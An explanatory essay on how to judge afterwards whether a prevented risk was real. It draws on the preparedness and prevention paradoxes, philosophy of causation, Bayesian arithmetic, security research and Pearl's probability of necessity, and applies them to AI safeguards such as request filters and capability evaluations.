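# Judging afterwards whether an AI risk was real when the measures against it worked

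## Why a prevented disaster leaves little evidence

People often act against a harm before it arrives. Health authorities vaccinate, governments ban a chemical, programmers repair software ahead of a deadline, and a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) may keep a system from the public because criminals could use it. If the harm then does not occur, either the danger was real and the action stopped it, or the danger never amounted to much and the action changed nothing. It is hard to tell which, because successful prevention removes the event that would have settled the question. The answer matters because people decide how to treat the next warning partly by what they believe about the last one.

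The difficulty is easier to see in a table, which uses two terms. A mitigation is any action meant to make a feared harm less likely or less severe. A quiet outcome is one in which the harm did not occur or was far smaller than feared.

| | Someone applied a mitigation | Nobody applied a mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | Quiet outcome: the mitigation prevented the harm | The harm occurs |
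| The danger was never real | Quiet outcome: the mitigation was needless | Quiet outcome: the warning was a false alarm |

If nobody acts against a risk, people eventually learn whether it was real, because the harm either occurs or doesn't. If people act and no harm follows, either the measures prevented it or the risk was never real. An observer who knows only that people acted and that nothing happened cannot tell which. The money spent and the relief afterwards look the same in both cases.

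The table is coarse, since mitigations sometimes fail or only partly work. A danger can also be real but smaller than the warning claimed, or it can be a one-in-ten chance of disaster, which would usually have passed without harm even if nobody had acted. Partial failure is in some ways the most informative result. Complete success leaves no breakdowns to study, but if a few protected systems break down badly, an investigator can begin to estimate what harm the others avoided.

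### The preparedness paradox

The preparedness paradox is that effective action against a danger makes the danger look, afterwards, as if it had never been serious. TechRadar's *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past*, an opinion piece by a security director at the consultancy CGI, uses the Year 2000 computer problem as an example and describes a successfully mitigated threat as looking, in hindsight, "remarkably like a threat that was exaggerated".

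The phrase "preparedness paradox" is older than this meaning. In July 1949 General Omar Bradley, then Chief of Staff of the US Army, told a congressional subcommittee that military planners continually faced such a paradox. Paying for readiness year after year could bankrupt the country, but without that spending the Army could not perform its missions. In a Boston speech reported by Time magazine, he similarly argued that the United States could invest only so much in its own security. Bradley's concern was what a country can afford, and he made no claim about how a danger looks once someone has averted it.

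The present sense spread with Covid-19, often under a different name. Munshi (2020), in *The 'prevention paradox'*, wrote that by that May people had begun to declare that governments had grossly over-reacted, and that a policy that had greatly benefited a nation's health left many individuals aware only of its burdens. *Weaponizing the paradox of prevention*, in Maclean's, quoted Emilie Mazzacurati, the founder of a firm that sells data on climate risk, as saying "if you do things right, it means you're never proven right". The article raised the concern that the better people flattened the curve of infections, the more of them would question the effort, and the harder it would become to ask for sacrifices against climate change.

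The term "prevention paradox" had an earlier meaning. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had used it since 1981 for the fact that most cases of a disease can arise among people at low or moderate risk, simply because there are so many of them. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* gives the example of alcohol, where moderate drinkers account for more of the total burden of disease than heavy drinkers do. In Rose's own figures on Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 each had a very small risk, about 0.7 per thousand births, yet they had half of all affected children, while mothers of 40 and over, at far higher individual risk, had 13%. A measure that covers everybody may therefore do a great deal for the population but very little for any one participant, which is how *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* quotes the paradox.

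In Rose's cases, a trial or a national death rate can show that the measure works. His puzzle is why a person should give up something pleasant for a benefit that will almost certainly go to someone else. The preparedness paradox arises when that population-level evidence is missing. The two ideas overlap in one respect, which may be why people confuse them. Rose remarked that few patients are grateful for preventive medicine, because its successes are non-events.

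A self-defeating prophecy is a third thing, a prediction that causes its own failure. The biblical Jonah announces the destruction of Nineveh, the inhabitants repent, and the city survives. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, calls it by the sociologist Robert Merton's older name, the "suicidal prophecy", and treats it as the mirror image of the self-fulfilling kind, in which a false belief makes itself true (depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails). Biggs sets the suicidal variety aside for lack of space, but the analysis of the self-fulfilling one carries over. It has two parts, a causal sequence and a misunderstanding of that sequence by the people involved. Turned round, the causal sequence runs like this:

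1. People believe that a harm is coming.
2. They therefore act.
3. Because they acted, the harm does not come.

A false alarm runs almost identically:

1. People believe that a harm is coming, although it is not.
2. They therefore act.
3. The harm does not come, and would have stayed away in any case.

The preparedness paradox is the mistake of concluding that a danger was never real when precautions in fact prevented the disaster. It differs from a self-defeating prophecy, which is a warning that leads people to prevent what it predicts. Either can occur without the other. For example, a levee may keep land dry for so many years that people believe the land never floods and build houses on it, even if nobody ever predicted a flood.

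Biggs's test for telling such sequences apart is to change only the belief and see whether the outcome changes. Psychologists have done this with schoolteachers, by convincing them that randomly chosen pupils had unusual promise and then comparing those pupils with the rest at the end of the year. The equivalent experiment for a feared catastrophe would mean leaving randomly chosen people unprotected, which is rarely possible and usually indefensible.

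A forecast of Covid-19 deaths in Britain was a prophecy of this kind. The philosopher of science Maarten Boudry described the case in *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*, written in the spring of 2020 while events were still unfolding. On 16 March a team at Imperial College London published a model that projected about half a million deaths in Britain if the virus spread unchecked, and about 250,000 under the milder measures the government then favoured. Within days the government imposed much stricter measures. When Neil Ferguson, the report's lead author, later lowered the expected toll, sceptics said he had admitted his mistake. Ferguson answered that the lower figure assumed the new restrictions, and that his estimate for a country without them had not changed.

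Boudry argues that a critic of the lockdown should compare its costs with the number of people who would have died without it. The actual death toll does not supply that number. The comparison needs a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. This is correct, and it means that the actual toll is a bad reason to reject the model that predicted half a million deaths. But it gives no reason to think the model was right. The sceptics disputed the model's accuracy, and Boudry allows that a faulty assumption may have spoiled the prediction.

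### False credit

The opposite error, false credit, is to credit a measure with preventing a harm that would not have happened even without it. The usual illustration is an old joke about elephants. In the version that Berson (2010) told on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, in *Kryponite and garlic*, a guest notices strings of garlic at the door and windows of his host's house, and the host explains that they keep out the elephants. When the guest objects that garlic would hardly stop an elephant, the host asks whether he has seen any around the house.

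The same exchange on the list includes a version in which a New Yorker constantly snaps his fingers to keep elephants away and takes their absence from the city as proof that this works. A blogger had used it against defenders of the Bush administration who justified its harsh interrogation methods by pointing out that no attacks had occurred since 11 September 2001.

The joke works because the listener already knows, from outside the story, that no elephants roam New York. The blogger's target was different because one terrible attack had happened, and nobody knew how many others would have followed under gentler methods. The inference from "no attacks" to "the methods worked" is still a bad one, but the comparison with elephants does not establish that the methods did nothing. It assumes that there were no further attacks to prevent, which is the question in dispute.

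The preparedness paradox also assumes what it is meant to prove when people use it as an argument. To say that someone has fallen for it, a speaker must already know that the danger was real and that the action worked, since both are part of the definition. An accusation of false credit likewise assumes that the harm was never coming. If an official says that the quiet outcome proves the policy right, a critic replies that nothing would have happened anyway, and the official answers that the critic has fallen for the preparedness paradox, neither has given any evidence about the danger.

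Something similar happened with South Korea and Singapore in 2020. Death rates among people with confirmed infections there were low, and commentators such as Richard Epstein of the Hoover Institution, an American policy institute, cited them as a sign that the world was overestimating the virus. Boudry attributed them to swift and drastic measures. The rates alone were consistent with both explanations, but evidence from elsewhere favoured Boudry's, above all from northern Italy, where the epidemic was some ten days ahead of the rest of Europe and doctors were choosing which patients to treat. He went too far, though, in betting that the same sceptics would later call the pandemic less bad than predicted, and in classing that claim as a fallacy before anyone could check it, since a person who says a danger was smaller than forecast may be right.

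Better publicity for preventive work would not remove the difficulty either. *Trust is Gone*, a LessWrong post about public warnings of AI disaster, treats the preparedness paradox as almost always a failure of communication. On this view, people dismissed the Year 2000 problem because they never learned how much work had gone into avoiding it. They may well not have known, but the amount of work doesn't show that the risk was real, since needless mitigations can be enormous too. An account of the work helps if it includes what the workers found, such as faults that would have caused a breakdown.

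### The same problem in AI

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. It consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the program produces useful text, code or images. Developers don't program its abilities line by line, so they have to discover many of them by testing. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find security holes in software. A red team is a group of people or programs that try to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses.

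Developers respond to what they find by adding safeguards in or around the model. They may train it to refuse certain requests, put a filter between it and its users, or restrict who gets access. Some developers also set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. These measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and then remove the safeguards.

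In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha finds that the leading companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention, through capability evaluations, conditions for release and limits on use, and neglect the capacity to coordinate a response when prevention fails. If these policies succeed, the result is a series of uneventful outcomes, each of which belongs somewhere in the left-hand column of the table.

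The ambiguity is also fairly new, and Anton Leicht argues in his essay *Against Wake-Up Calls* that it grows as models improve. Earlier models would do most of what a user asked but were rarely of much help in causing harm, so a lack of harm had a simple explanation. As models become able to help, safeguards at several stages have to prevent harm, which leads to a version of what Leicht calls the prevention paradox (in the Covid-19 sense). A public that sees no disaster cannot easily tell a harmless model from a dangerous one under good control. Leicht adds that open-source models may change this if they catch up with the most advanced ones. Similar abilities would then be in use with weaker safeguards or none, which would reduce safety but provide some of the missing evidence.

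A further complication with AI is that the company holding the evidence is often the one that found the danger, applied the remedy and reported that it worked. Outsiders may read that an early version of a model did something alarming, but that version usually stays inside the company, and the later version they can use does not do it. Outside testers examine some models before release, but generally with whatever access the developer grants.

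The company has reasons both to exaggerate a risk and to play it down, so a reader cannot correct for its bias by assuming that it always does one or the other. A reassuring report makes a product easier to sell, but a frightening one can make the product look powerful and the company conscientious. *Trust is Gone* notes that if Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, appear to be the only ones talking about a threat to humanity's existence, their warnings look like marketing to investors. That impression is mistaken, since many academics with nothing to sell have given the same warning. But an outsider cannot learn from the academics' agreement about AI in general whether a particular company's safeguard prevented a particular harm.

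## What it means to say that a risk was real

People who argue over whether a past risk was real often agree about what happened and mean different things by "real". The word can stand for at least four claims:

1. The harm would have happened if nobody had applied the mitigation.
2. The harm had a substantial chance of happening.
3. The evidence available at the time justified the fear.
4. The means of causing the harm existed, whether or not anyone would have used them.

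A harm that would have happened, or could easily have happened, needs some means of happening. Apart from that, the claims can come apart.

Suppose a bomb squad defuses a device in a railway station, and a laboratory later finds that the explosive was inert. The device could never have gone off, but the squad had good reason to treat it as live. Or suppose the police take a loaded shotgun from a farmer who never meant to fire it at anyone. They have removed the means of a killing but have not prevented one, since barring an accident there was hardly any chance that he would shoot someone.

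A gambler is about to bet his savings that a die will not land on six when a friend drags him away from the table. The croupier throws anyway and the die lands on three. The gambler would have lost nothing, but the bet had a one-in-six chance of losing him everything. Conversely, a traveller cancels a flight because of a bad dream, and the plane hits a flock of birds and crashes, killing everyone on board. She would have died, although the chance of dying on any one airline flight is tiny and a dream is no evidence of danger.

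| | Would have happened | Substantial chance | Fear justified | Means existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert bomb | No | No | Yes | No |
| Farmer's shotgun | No | No | Depends on what the police knew about him | Yes |
| Gambler's bet | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cancelled flight | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Whether a chance counts as substantial depends on the harm. Most people would accept a one-in-six chance of a parking fine, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of a city being destroyed would be far too high. Giving a number, even a rough one, is better than arguing over whether the chance is "substantial".

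The gambler's case has a clear answer only because the croupier threw the die. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, discuss a genuinely random coin toss. Before anyone tosses the coin, it seems wrong to say that it would land heads. But if a person declines a bet on the toss and the coin then lands in his favour, the other party can fairly tell him that he would have won (an example they owe to Sidney Morgenbesser). When a mitigation stops a chance process before it starts, there may be no fact about whether the harm would have happened, only a fact about how likely it was. An epidemic that health workers stop at the first case is more like the untossed coin than the croupier's die.

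### Compared with what?

To say that a harm would have happened without the mitigation is to compare the actual course of events with another one, the baseline. The words "without the mitigation" leave open which one. Take a hospital that replaces its worn-out emergency generator. Suppose that the old machine would certainly have failed in the next power cut, that engineers could then have repaired it in four hours, and that the district has a one-in-ten chance of a power cut in any given year. The value of the replacement depends on the baseline:

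- If the alternative was to do nothing, ever, the replacement prevented a long blackout on the wards, and probably deaths, since a power cut would have come sooner or later.
- If the alternative was ordinary repair after the breakdown ("fix on failure"), it prevented at most four hours without power.
- If the alternative was to buy the same generator a year later, it removed a one-in-ten chance of facing a power cut with a broken machine.

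All three statements are true of the same purchase. The manager who has to defend the cost will probably compare the purchase with doing nothing, and a critic will compare it with ordinary repair. Neither is wrong about the generator. Northcott, in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*, notes that philosophers generally agree that context determines which alternative a causal claim refers to, but have no objective procedure for identifying it and must judge case by case. For judging a decision, the natural baseline is the best option that the people involved would realistically have taken otherwise. This is seldom inaction, because people tend to react once a harm begins.

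The Imperial College forecast of Covid-19 deaths in Britain gave two baselines, one for an unchecked epidemic and one for the milder measures first planned. The figure for the unchecked epidemic was higher by about a quarter of a million deaths. Two people who accept the model completely can therefore differ by that many when they estimate how many lives the lockdown saved, depending on which baseline they compare with the actual toll.

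If the baseline is later action, a further question is whether postponing a harm counts as preventing it. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) mentions the doctors who treated the wounds of the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly so that he would live to be hanged. They kept him from dying of his wounds, but Lewis counts them, along with the judge and the hangman, among the causes of his death by hanging.

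*Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, a survey of the field by the philosopher John Collins, sets out Lewis's objections to the view that a death on a different day is a different event, so that every delay prevents something. People ordinarily treat a postponed seminar talk as the same talk. The view also produces false causes. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the pudding that delayed the victim's death would count as a cause of it.

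The practical remedy is to put a date on the claim. "The measure prevented the harm until the end of the year" can be true even if the harm occurs the following January. The delay may still have been very valuable, for instance if people used the time to build a defence.

### Danger beyond existing tools

When the feared harm comes from a new tool, the choice of baseline determines whether we measure total or marginal risk. Total risk is all the harm expected once the tool is available, including harm people could have done without it. Marginal risk is the expected harm the tool adds beyond what existing tools already make possible.

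Suppose criminals defraud 1,000 people a year with existing methods. A new program appears, and the yearly number rises to 1,050. Police find that criminals used the program in 300 of these frauds. The program's marginal harm is 50 frauds, because the other 250 would have happened by older methods. A newspaper that reported 300 victims of the new program would be correct, but a safeguard that took the program away from every criminal would spare only 50 people.

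Marginal risk is therefore the better guide to what restricting one tool can achieve, but it can mislead when many similar tools arrive together. If ten companies release equally dangerous programs, each can truthfully say that its own adds almost nothing to the risk from the other nine, even though withdrawing all ten might reduce the risk a lot.

### The catcher and the wall

Safeguards can duplicate one another, as dangerous tools can, and philosophers of causation have studied the resulting puzzle for decades. A well-known version comes from Collins's 2000 paper "Preemptive Prevention". A person catches a ball heading for a window, while someone else has leapt up behind, ready to catch it if the first person misses. Intuitively, the first person saved the window. But if a brick wall replaces the second person, people become reluctant to say that the catch saved the window, as Collins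 and colleagues summarise the case. Yet in both versions the window would have survived without the catch.

An outcome is counterfactually dependent on an action if it would not have occurred without that action. The simplest theory says that causing something consists in nothing more than this, and backups are a problem for it. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, shows the problem with a murder. An assassin poisons the victim's coffee, and if he had not, a backup would have done so. Let A be 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee, B be 1 if the backup does, and D be 1 if the victim dies, with 0 for "no" in each case. Then:

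- A = 1
- B = not A
- D = A or B

Replacing the line A = 1 with A = 0 shows what would have happened without the assassin. B becomes 1 and D is still 1, so the death does not depend on the assassin, although people readily judge that he killed the victim. The example of the ball and the window has the same structure, with an unbroken window in place of the death.

Northcott keeps the simple theory and accepts its implication that the catcher did not save the window, whatever stood behind him. His main reason is that medicine and the social sciences, and often the law, look for causes by asking what difference they make. He also tested people's intuitions, with about 40 respondents for each story. In one story, a fielder catches a ball heading toward the moon. People tended to disagree that the catch prevented the ball from reaching the moon, averaging 5.80 on a scale from 1 (strongly agree)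 to 7 (strongly disagree). But when a meteorite shattered a window just before another would have, people tended to agree that it was a cause, averaging 2.24.

Northcott regards the verdict on the meteorite as an illusion that fades when a story makes it obvious that the outcome was inevitable. His data do not establish this, and he acknowledges that they would also fit the opposite view, that people are wrong about the fielder. Gravity is also an unusually reliable backup, so the moon story is much more like Collins's wall than his second catcher.

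Other philosophers credit whatever actually stopped the threat. The ball never reached the wall, so the catcher must have saved the window. Ned Hall applies this reasoning to two fighter pilots, Billy and Hillary, who escort a bomber to its target. Billy shoots down an attacker, and Hillary would have done so if he had failed. In a passage quoted by Lewis, Hall argues that if Billy's shot would have been a cause of the bombing without Hillary there, it is still a cause with her there, because she adds only an alternative that plays no active part. Stephen Yablo reaches a similar verdict on such cases with a modified test, which removes the action but holds selected other facts fixed, such as the fact that the backup never touched anything. Collins and colleagues point out that the test's success depends heavily on having a principled way to select those facts.

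Collins suggests that people's verdicts depend on how far-fetched it would be for the backup to fail, since a second catcher might well fumble the ball but a brick wall would stop it. Lewis adopts this suggestion for a version of the case that he credits to Michael McDermott, and concludes that both verdicts are defensible. A speaker who takes seriously the possibility of the ball clearing the wall or smashing through it may credit the fielder, and a speaker who ignores that possibility may refuse to. Hitchcock suspects that no single coherent concept lies behind such judgements. He had already argued, in *Of Humean Bondage* (2003), that philosophers should describe the many ways in which events can be connected instead of looking for one causal relation.

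For someone who has to decide whether to keep a safeguard, the use of the word "prevented" matters less than the chance that the backup fails. Suppose that 100 requests to an AI model would each lead to a crime if the model answered. Two filters check every request in turn, and each filter on its own would stop 90 of the 100. The result depends on whether they miss the same requests:

| Filters in use | Crimes if the filters miss requests independently | Crimes if both miss the same requests |
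|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Either one alone | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 10 |

If the filters miss requests independently, the log will record 90 blocks by the first filter and 9 by the second. On Hall's view, the first filter prevented 90 crimes, which fairly describes what it blocked. But switching it off would add only 9 crimes, because the second filter would block most of the same requests. Switching off both would add 99.

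If the filters miss the same requests, removing either one changes nothing, so by the simple test neither prevented any crime. This is true of each filter separately, but an operator who removed both for that reason would face 90 more crimes, so the test also has to be applied to the pair. Collins's question about how easily the backup might fail is the most useful here, because an operator can answer it with a measured rate.

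### A filter and an empty log

These distinctions all apply in a hypothetical case where a model can give real help with a serious crime. Its developer filters requests for that help, and after a year the logs contain no such request from a capable person.

The case assumes that the means of harm existed, at least as far as the model's contribution goes. In practice this is hard to establish. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which presents AI as a "normal technology", warns that test scores are a poor guide to real use. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam. That was little indication of whether it could practise law, because the exam rewards memorised knowledge, which such models retrieve well. The essay recommends testing an application with professionals in realistic conditions. For a dangerous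 ability, the equivalent is to measure how much further people get with the model than without it. Even a large improvement would not show that they could obtain the materials or carry out the remaining steps.

The log neither supports nor refutes the claim that the crime would have happened without the filter. A capable criminal may have known about the filter and so never asked, or may have disguised the request so well that nobody recognised it. If the log is complete and the filter deterred nobody, then the crime would not have happened that year even without the filter.

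Whether the crime had a substantial chance of happening is still unknown. It depends on how many people have the skill and intention to commit it, and on how many of them would have turned to this model. An empty log is some evidence that such people are rare, but it is weaker evidence if they knew the model would refuse them. If another company's model offers the same help without a filter, the marginal risk was small, and this filter could have achieved little even if a capable person had asked.

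The fear was justified if the developer had good evidence for it when installing the filter, such as careful tests of the model's ability and police reports of criminals looking for this kind of help. The empty log came a year later, so it cannot count against the decision. A developer that had only a vague worry and ran no tests would have a weaker case, even if someone later turned out to have been planning the crime.

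### Praise, blame and the next decision

People can act only on the evidence they have or could reasonably have gathered, so praise and blame should depend on whether that evidence justified the fear. The bomb squad deserves credit for its care with the inert device, but the traveller deserves none for foresight, even though cancelling the flight saved her life. Judging either by the result would be outcome bias. Northcott observes that a risky act can be blameworthy even when it leads to no disaster, and by the same reasoning a careful act can be praiseworthy even when no disaster was coming. Ignorance isn't always an excuse, however. A squad that left its scanner in the van would be responsible for not knowing what the scanner could have shown.

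Deciding what to do next time is different because it depends on what the measure will achieve. An organisation that wants to know whether its spending made a difference has to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. To decide whether to spend the money again, it also needs to know how likely the harm is, and a single result can be a bad guide to that. The die landed on three, but the gambler's next bet will carry the same one-in-six chance of ruin, so his friend should stop him again. The traveller was right about one flight by luck and has no reason to cancel another.

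What people later learn about the danger is evidence for future decisions. If laboratories find that a hundred devices from the same bomb-maker were all inert, nobody should blame the bomb squad for treating the early ones as live, but the squad would have good reason to close fewer streets for the next one.

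## How much a quiet outcome proves

A quiet outcome is some evidence about the danger, and Bayes' rule, a rule of probability theory, gives a way to calculate how much. As Thomas (2024) explains in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, evidence shifts belief towards the hypotheses that made it likely, in proportion to how likely they made it. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how likely a quiet outcome was if the danger was real, compared with how likely it was if the danger was not real.

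### A worked example

Suppose a warning has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, the harm has an 80% chance of happening unless someone acts. If it is wrong, the harm will not happen either way. People then apply a mitigation that removes a fraction e of the chance of harm, where e is 0 for a useless mitigation and 1 for a perfect one.

The arithmetic is easiest with 100 such warnings, 50 right and 50 false alarms. If the mitigation is useless, 40 of the 50 real dangers end in harm and 10 pass by luck. The 50 false alarms also end quietly, which makes 60 quiet outcomes. Only 10 of those 60 involved a real danger, so someone who learns that nothing happened should lower their belief in the danger from 50% to about 17%. A mitigation that works changes the result:

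| Fraction of the chance removed (e) | Real dangers that end quietly | False alarms that end quietly | Belief that the danger was real, after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 46 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48% |
| 1 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |

If p is the probability beforehand that the risk was real, h is the chance that a real risk would cause harm without mitigation, and e is the fraction by which the measures reduce that chance, then the probability that the risk was real after a quiet outcome is p(1 − h(1 − e)) / [p(1 − h(1 − e)) + (1 − p)].

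The more effective a mitigation is known to be, the less a quiet outcome shows about whether the danger was real. If people know the mitigation is perfect, they expect a quiet outcome whether or not the danger is real, so seeing one should not change their minds. A quiet outcome can lower belief in a danger or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it, which is why the last column never rises above 50%, the belief everyone started with.

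How much a quiet outcome lowers the belief that the danger was real also depends on how likely a real danger was to cause harm and on how often that chance recurs. If a real danger had only a 10% chance of causing harm, a quiet outcome without any mitigation would lower the belief only from 50% to 47%. If the 80% chance recurs every year, ten quiet years in a row lower the belief to 30% when e is 0.9, and to less than 1% when e is 0.5. When e is 1, the belief stays at 50% however many quiet years pass.

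### When nobody knows whether the mitigation works

In practice people are usually unsure about e. Suppose they think that the mitigation is equally likely to be useless (e = 0) or good (e = 0.9). The 100 warnings then divide like this:

| | Warnings | End in harm | End quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger, useless mitigation | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Real danger, good mitigation | 25 | 2 | 23 |
| False alarm | 50 | 0 | 50 |

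Of the 78 quiet outcomes, 28 involved a real danger, so belief in the danger falls to about 36%. But the mitigation was good in 23 of those 28, so someone who assumes the danger was real should raise their confidence in the mitigation from 50% to about 82%. This may be why officials so often feel vindicated by an uneventful year. Their increased confidence is correct if the danger was real, but the uneventful year is also evidence that it wasn't.

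Of the 25 real dangers with a good mitigation, 5 would have passed without harm anyway and 2 caused harm in spite of it, so the mitigation prevented 18 disasters. There were also 50 false alarms. A quiet outcome rules out the 22 cases that ended in harm, which raises the share of prevented disasters from 18% to 23% and the share of false alarms from 50% to 64%. The ratio between the two stays at 18 to 50, because every case of either kind ends quietly, so a quiet outcome alone can never favour "real and prevented" over "never real". An official who says that the quiet year has made it more likely that the policy prevented a disaster is right, but it has also made it more likely, in exactly the same proportion, that there was nothing to prevent.

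An outcome can't test someone's belief in a danger if they choose e, the effectiveness of the mitigation, afterwards to protect that belief. For example, a campaigner might start out 50% confident that the danger is real. If no harm occurs, he says the mitigation must have been perfect and stays at 50%. If harm does occur, he says the mitigation was too weak and goes up to 100%. His confidence can't fall in either case.

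Averaging over the 100 warnings shows that this must be a mistake. Suppose e is really 0.5, so that 20 of them end in harm. The campaigner finishes at 100% in those 20 cases and at 50% in the other 80, an average of 60%. But if he can work out beforehand that the evidence will on average bring him to 60%, he has no reason to start at 50%. Someone who holds e at 0.5 throughout finishes at 100% in 20 cases and at 37.5% in 80, an average of 50%, which is where she began. A sceptic who declares every mitigation useless once nothing has happened makes the opposite mistake and averages 33%.

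The value of e therefore has to come from evidence other than the quiet outcome, such as a trial of the mitigation, and people have to commit to that value before they know the outcome.

### Claims that no outcome can refute

This is an old problem in computer security. If a company makes its staff change their passwords every month and nobody breaks in, the company can't tell whether the rule helped. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains that one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no period of trouble-free use shows that it is secure, because an attack may still come later.

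Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, concludes from this that it is easier to refute the claim that a protective measure is sufficient than the claim that it is necessary. A break-in at a place that used the measure shows that it was not sufficient. Showing that it is unnecessary would require finding someone who is secure without it, but we can observe only that a person has come to no harm so far. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but someone who thinks long passwords are necessary can always answer that nobody has guessed it yet.

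Herley argues that, as a result, a new or even imagined attack is enough to justify adding a security measure, but no observation can justify removing one. The demands therefore pile up until nobody can meet them. For example, using a different password for every account protects the other accounts if one password is stolen, but a person with 100 accounts and reasonably strong random passwords would have to memorise as much information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Without evidence of what each measure achieves, nobody can rank the measures by importance either. Herley cites a survey in which 231 security experts differed greatly over which advice mattered most.

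One way to test the more modest claim that a measure improves security is to compare people who use it with people who don't. If the two groups fare equally well, the measure's defenders can still explain the result in several ways. The measure may help only in an emergency, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks. Attackers may have ignored the weakness it protects because they found an easier way in. Or the attack may be so rare, say one user in a million each year, that a difference would show up only among millions of users over several years. Herley accepts that each of these explanations can be true. The problem arises when a defender can pick whichever one is needed after seeing the result, just as the campaigner could freely choose e.

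His remedy is to state in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. For example, "If the ship sinks, more passengers will survive on ships with lifeboats" could turn out to be wrong. But a lack of attacks can't disprove "You need this against a sufficiently motivated attacker", because it can always be explained by saying that the attackers weren't motivated enough. Similarly, if a developer says that a chatbot needs a filter because some sufficiently skilled criminal would otherwise misuse it, a year without misuse won't count against the claim. An afternoon of testing could, however, disprove a prediction that the chatbot, with its filter off, will give working instructions for a named crime in at least half of all attempts. But that would test only whether the means of harm exist.

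Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, object to using falsification as the test of good security research. They criticize several official statements on the subject and a later survey by Herley and van Oorschot. They consider the philosophy behind the test outdated. They argue that scientists support claims by explaining mechanisms, intervening and using statistics, and that a rule about refutation does not help with the harder problem of making reliable observations.

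They are right that strict refutation asks too much. No quiet outcome in the worked example refuted the danger, but ten of them could reduce belief in it to almost nothing. The same applies to Herley's password. If thieves guessed such passwords at a rate of one in five each year, the chance of fifteen years without incident would be only about 3.5%. But the calculation needs a rate, and the claims Herley complains about never include one. He also explicitly takes no side on whether falsifiability separates science from non-science. His complaint is practical, that people who are wrong in this way will never find out, and a better philosophy of science does not change that.

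An engineer can lower a lifeboat into a harbour and count how many people it holds. This is good evidence of how well the lifeboat works, but no evidence that the ship will ever sink, so a measure can pass every test of whether it works and still be unnecessary. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos thought scientific theories and mathematical theorems do. This suits claims that a defence is sufficient, because every break-in supplies a counterexample, but a defence that nobody needed doesn't produce any.

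### The probability of necessity

An investigator can be more exact if many people or organisations faced the same danger and only some of them had the mitigation. The relevant quantity is then the probability of necessity, the chance that an organisation which applied the mitigation and came to no harm would have been harmed without it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the general version in 1999 as the probability, for any two events that both occurred, that the later one would not have occurred without the earlier one. Epidemiologists and courts usually apply it to harms, asking whether a patient would have stayed healthy without some exposure. Here the event to explain is the absence of harm. In the example with the unknown e, the probability of necessity was 18 out of 78, or 23%.

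That figure rested on assumed values. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how far data alone can pin the probability down. Suppose that 96% of protected organisations came through unharmed, against 72% of unprotected ones, and that chance alone decided who had protection, so that the two groups were otherwise alike. Then the probability of necessity lies between these limits:

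- Lower bound: (0.96 − 0.72) / 0.96 = 25%
- Upper bound: 0.28 / 0.96 = 29%

A range remains because nobody can observe the same organisation both with and without protection. Out of every 100 organisations, 28 would suffer harm if unprotected and 4 would suffer harm if protected, but the data do not show whether those 4 are among the 28. The two extreme possibilities are these:

| What would happen to each organisation | If the mitigation never causes harm | If the mitigation caused all 4 of the harms among the protected |
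|---|---|---|
| Unharmed either way | 72 | 68 |
| Harmed only without the mitigation | 24 | 28 |
| Harmed either way | 4 | 0 |
| Harmed only with the mitigation | 0 | 4 |
| Probability of necessity | 24 of 96 = 25% | 28 of 96 = 29% |

The lower bound is therefore exact if the mitigation never harms anyone who would otherwise have escaped harm, a condition Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. The condition may not hold, since a software repair can crash a computer that would have kept running, and a vaccine can have side effects. The more organisations the mitigation harmed, the more it must also have saved to produce the same totals.

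Even the upper figure may look low for a measure that cut the rate of harm from 28% to 4%. That six-sevenths reduction is a share of the organisations that would have been harmed without protection, whereas the upper figure is a share of all the protected organisations that came through unharmed. Most of these would have been fine anyway, so a manager who said that protection had saved one of them would usually be wrong. If protection never causes harm, the manager's claim is more likely true than false only when protection more than doubles the share that escapes harm, which is impossible if at least half would escape without it. Geoffrey Rose's prevention paradox applies here too.

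Extra information can narrow the range. Kuroki's *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (2012) derives tighter bounds from measurements of other characteristics of the people or organisations concerned. Suppose 28 of every 100 organisations run an old program, all of these break down if unprotected, and no others break down, protected or not. The 4 protected organisations that broke down must then be among those that would have broken down without protection, so the 25% figure is exact. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends the approach to cases where investigators know only some of the causal relationships.

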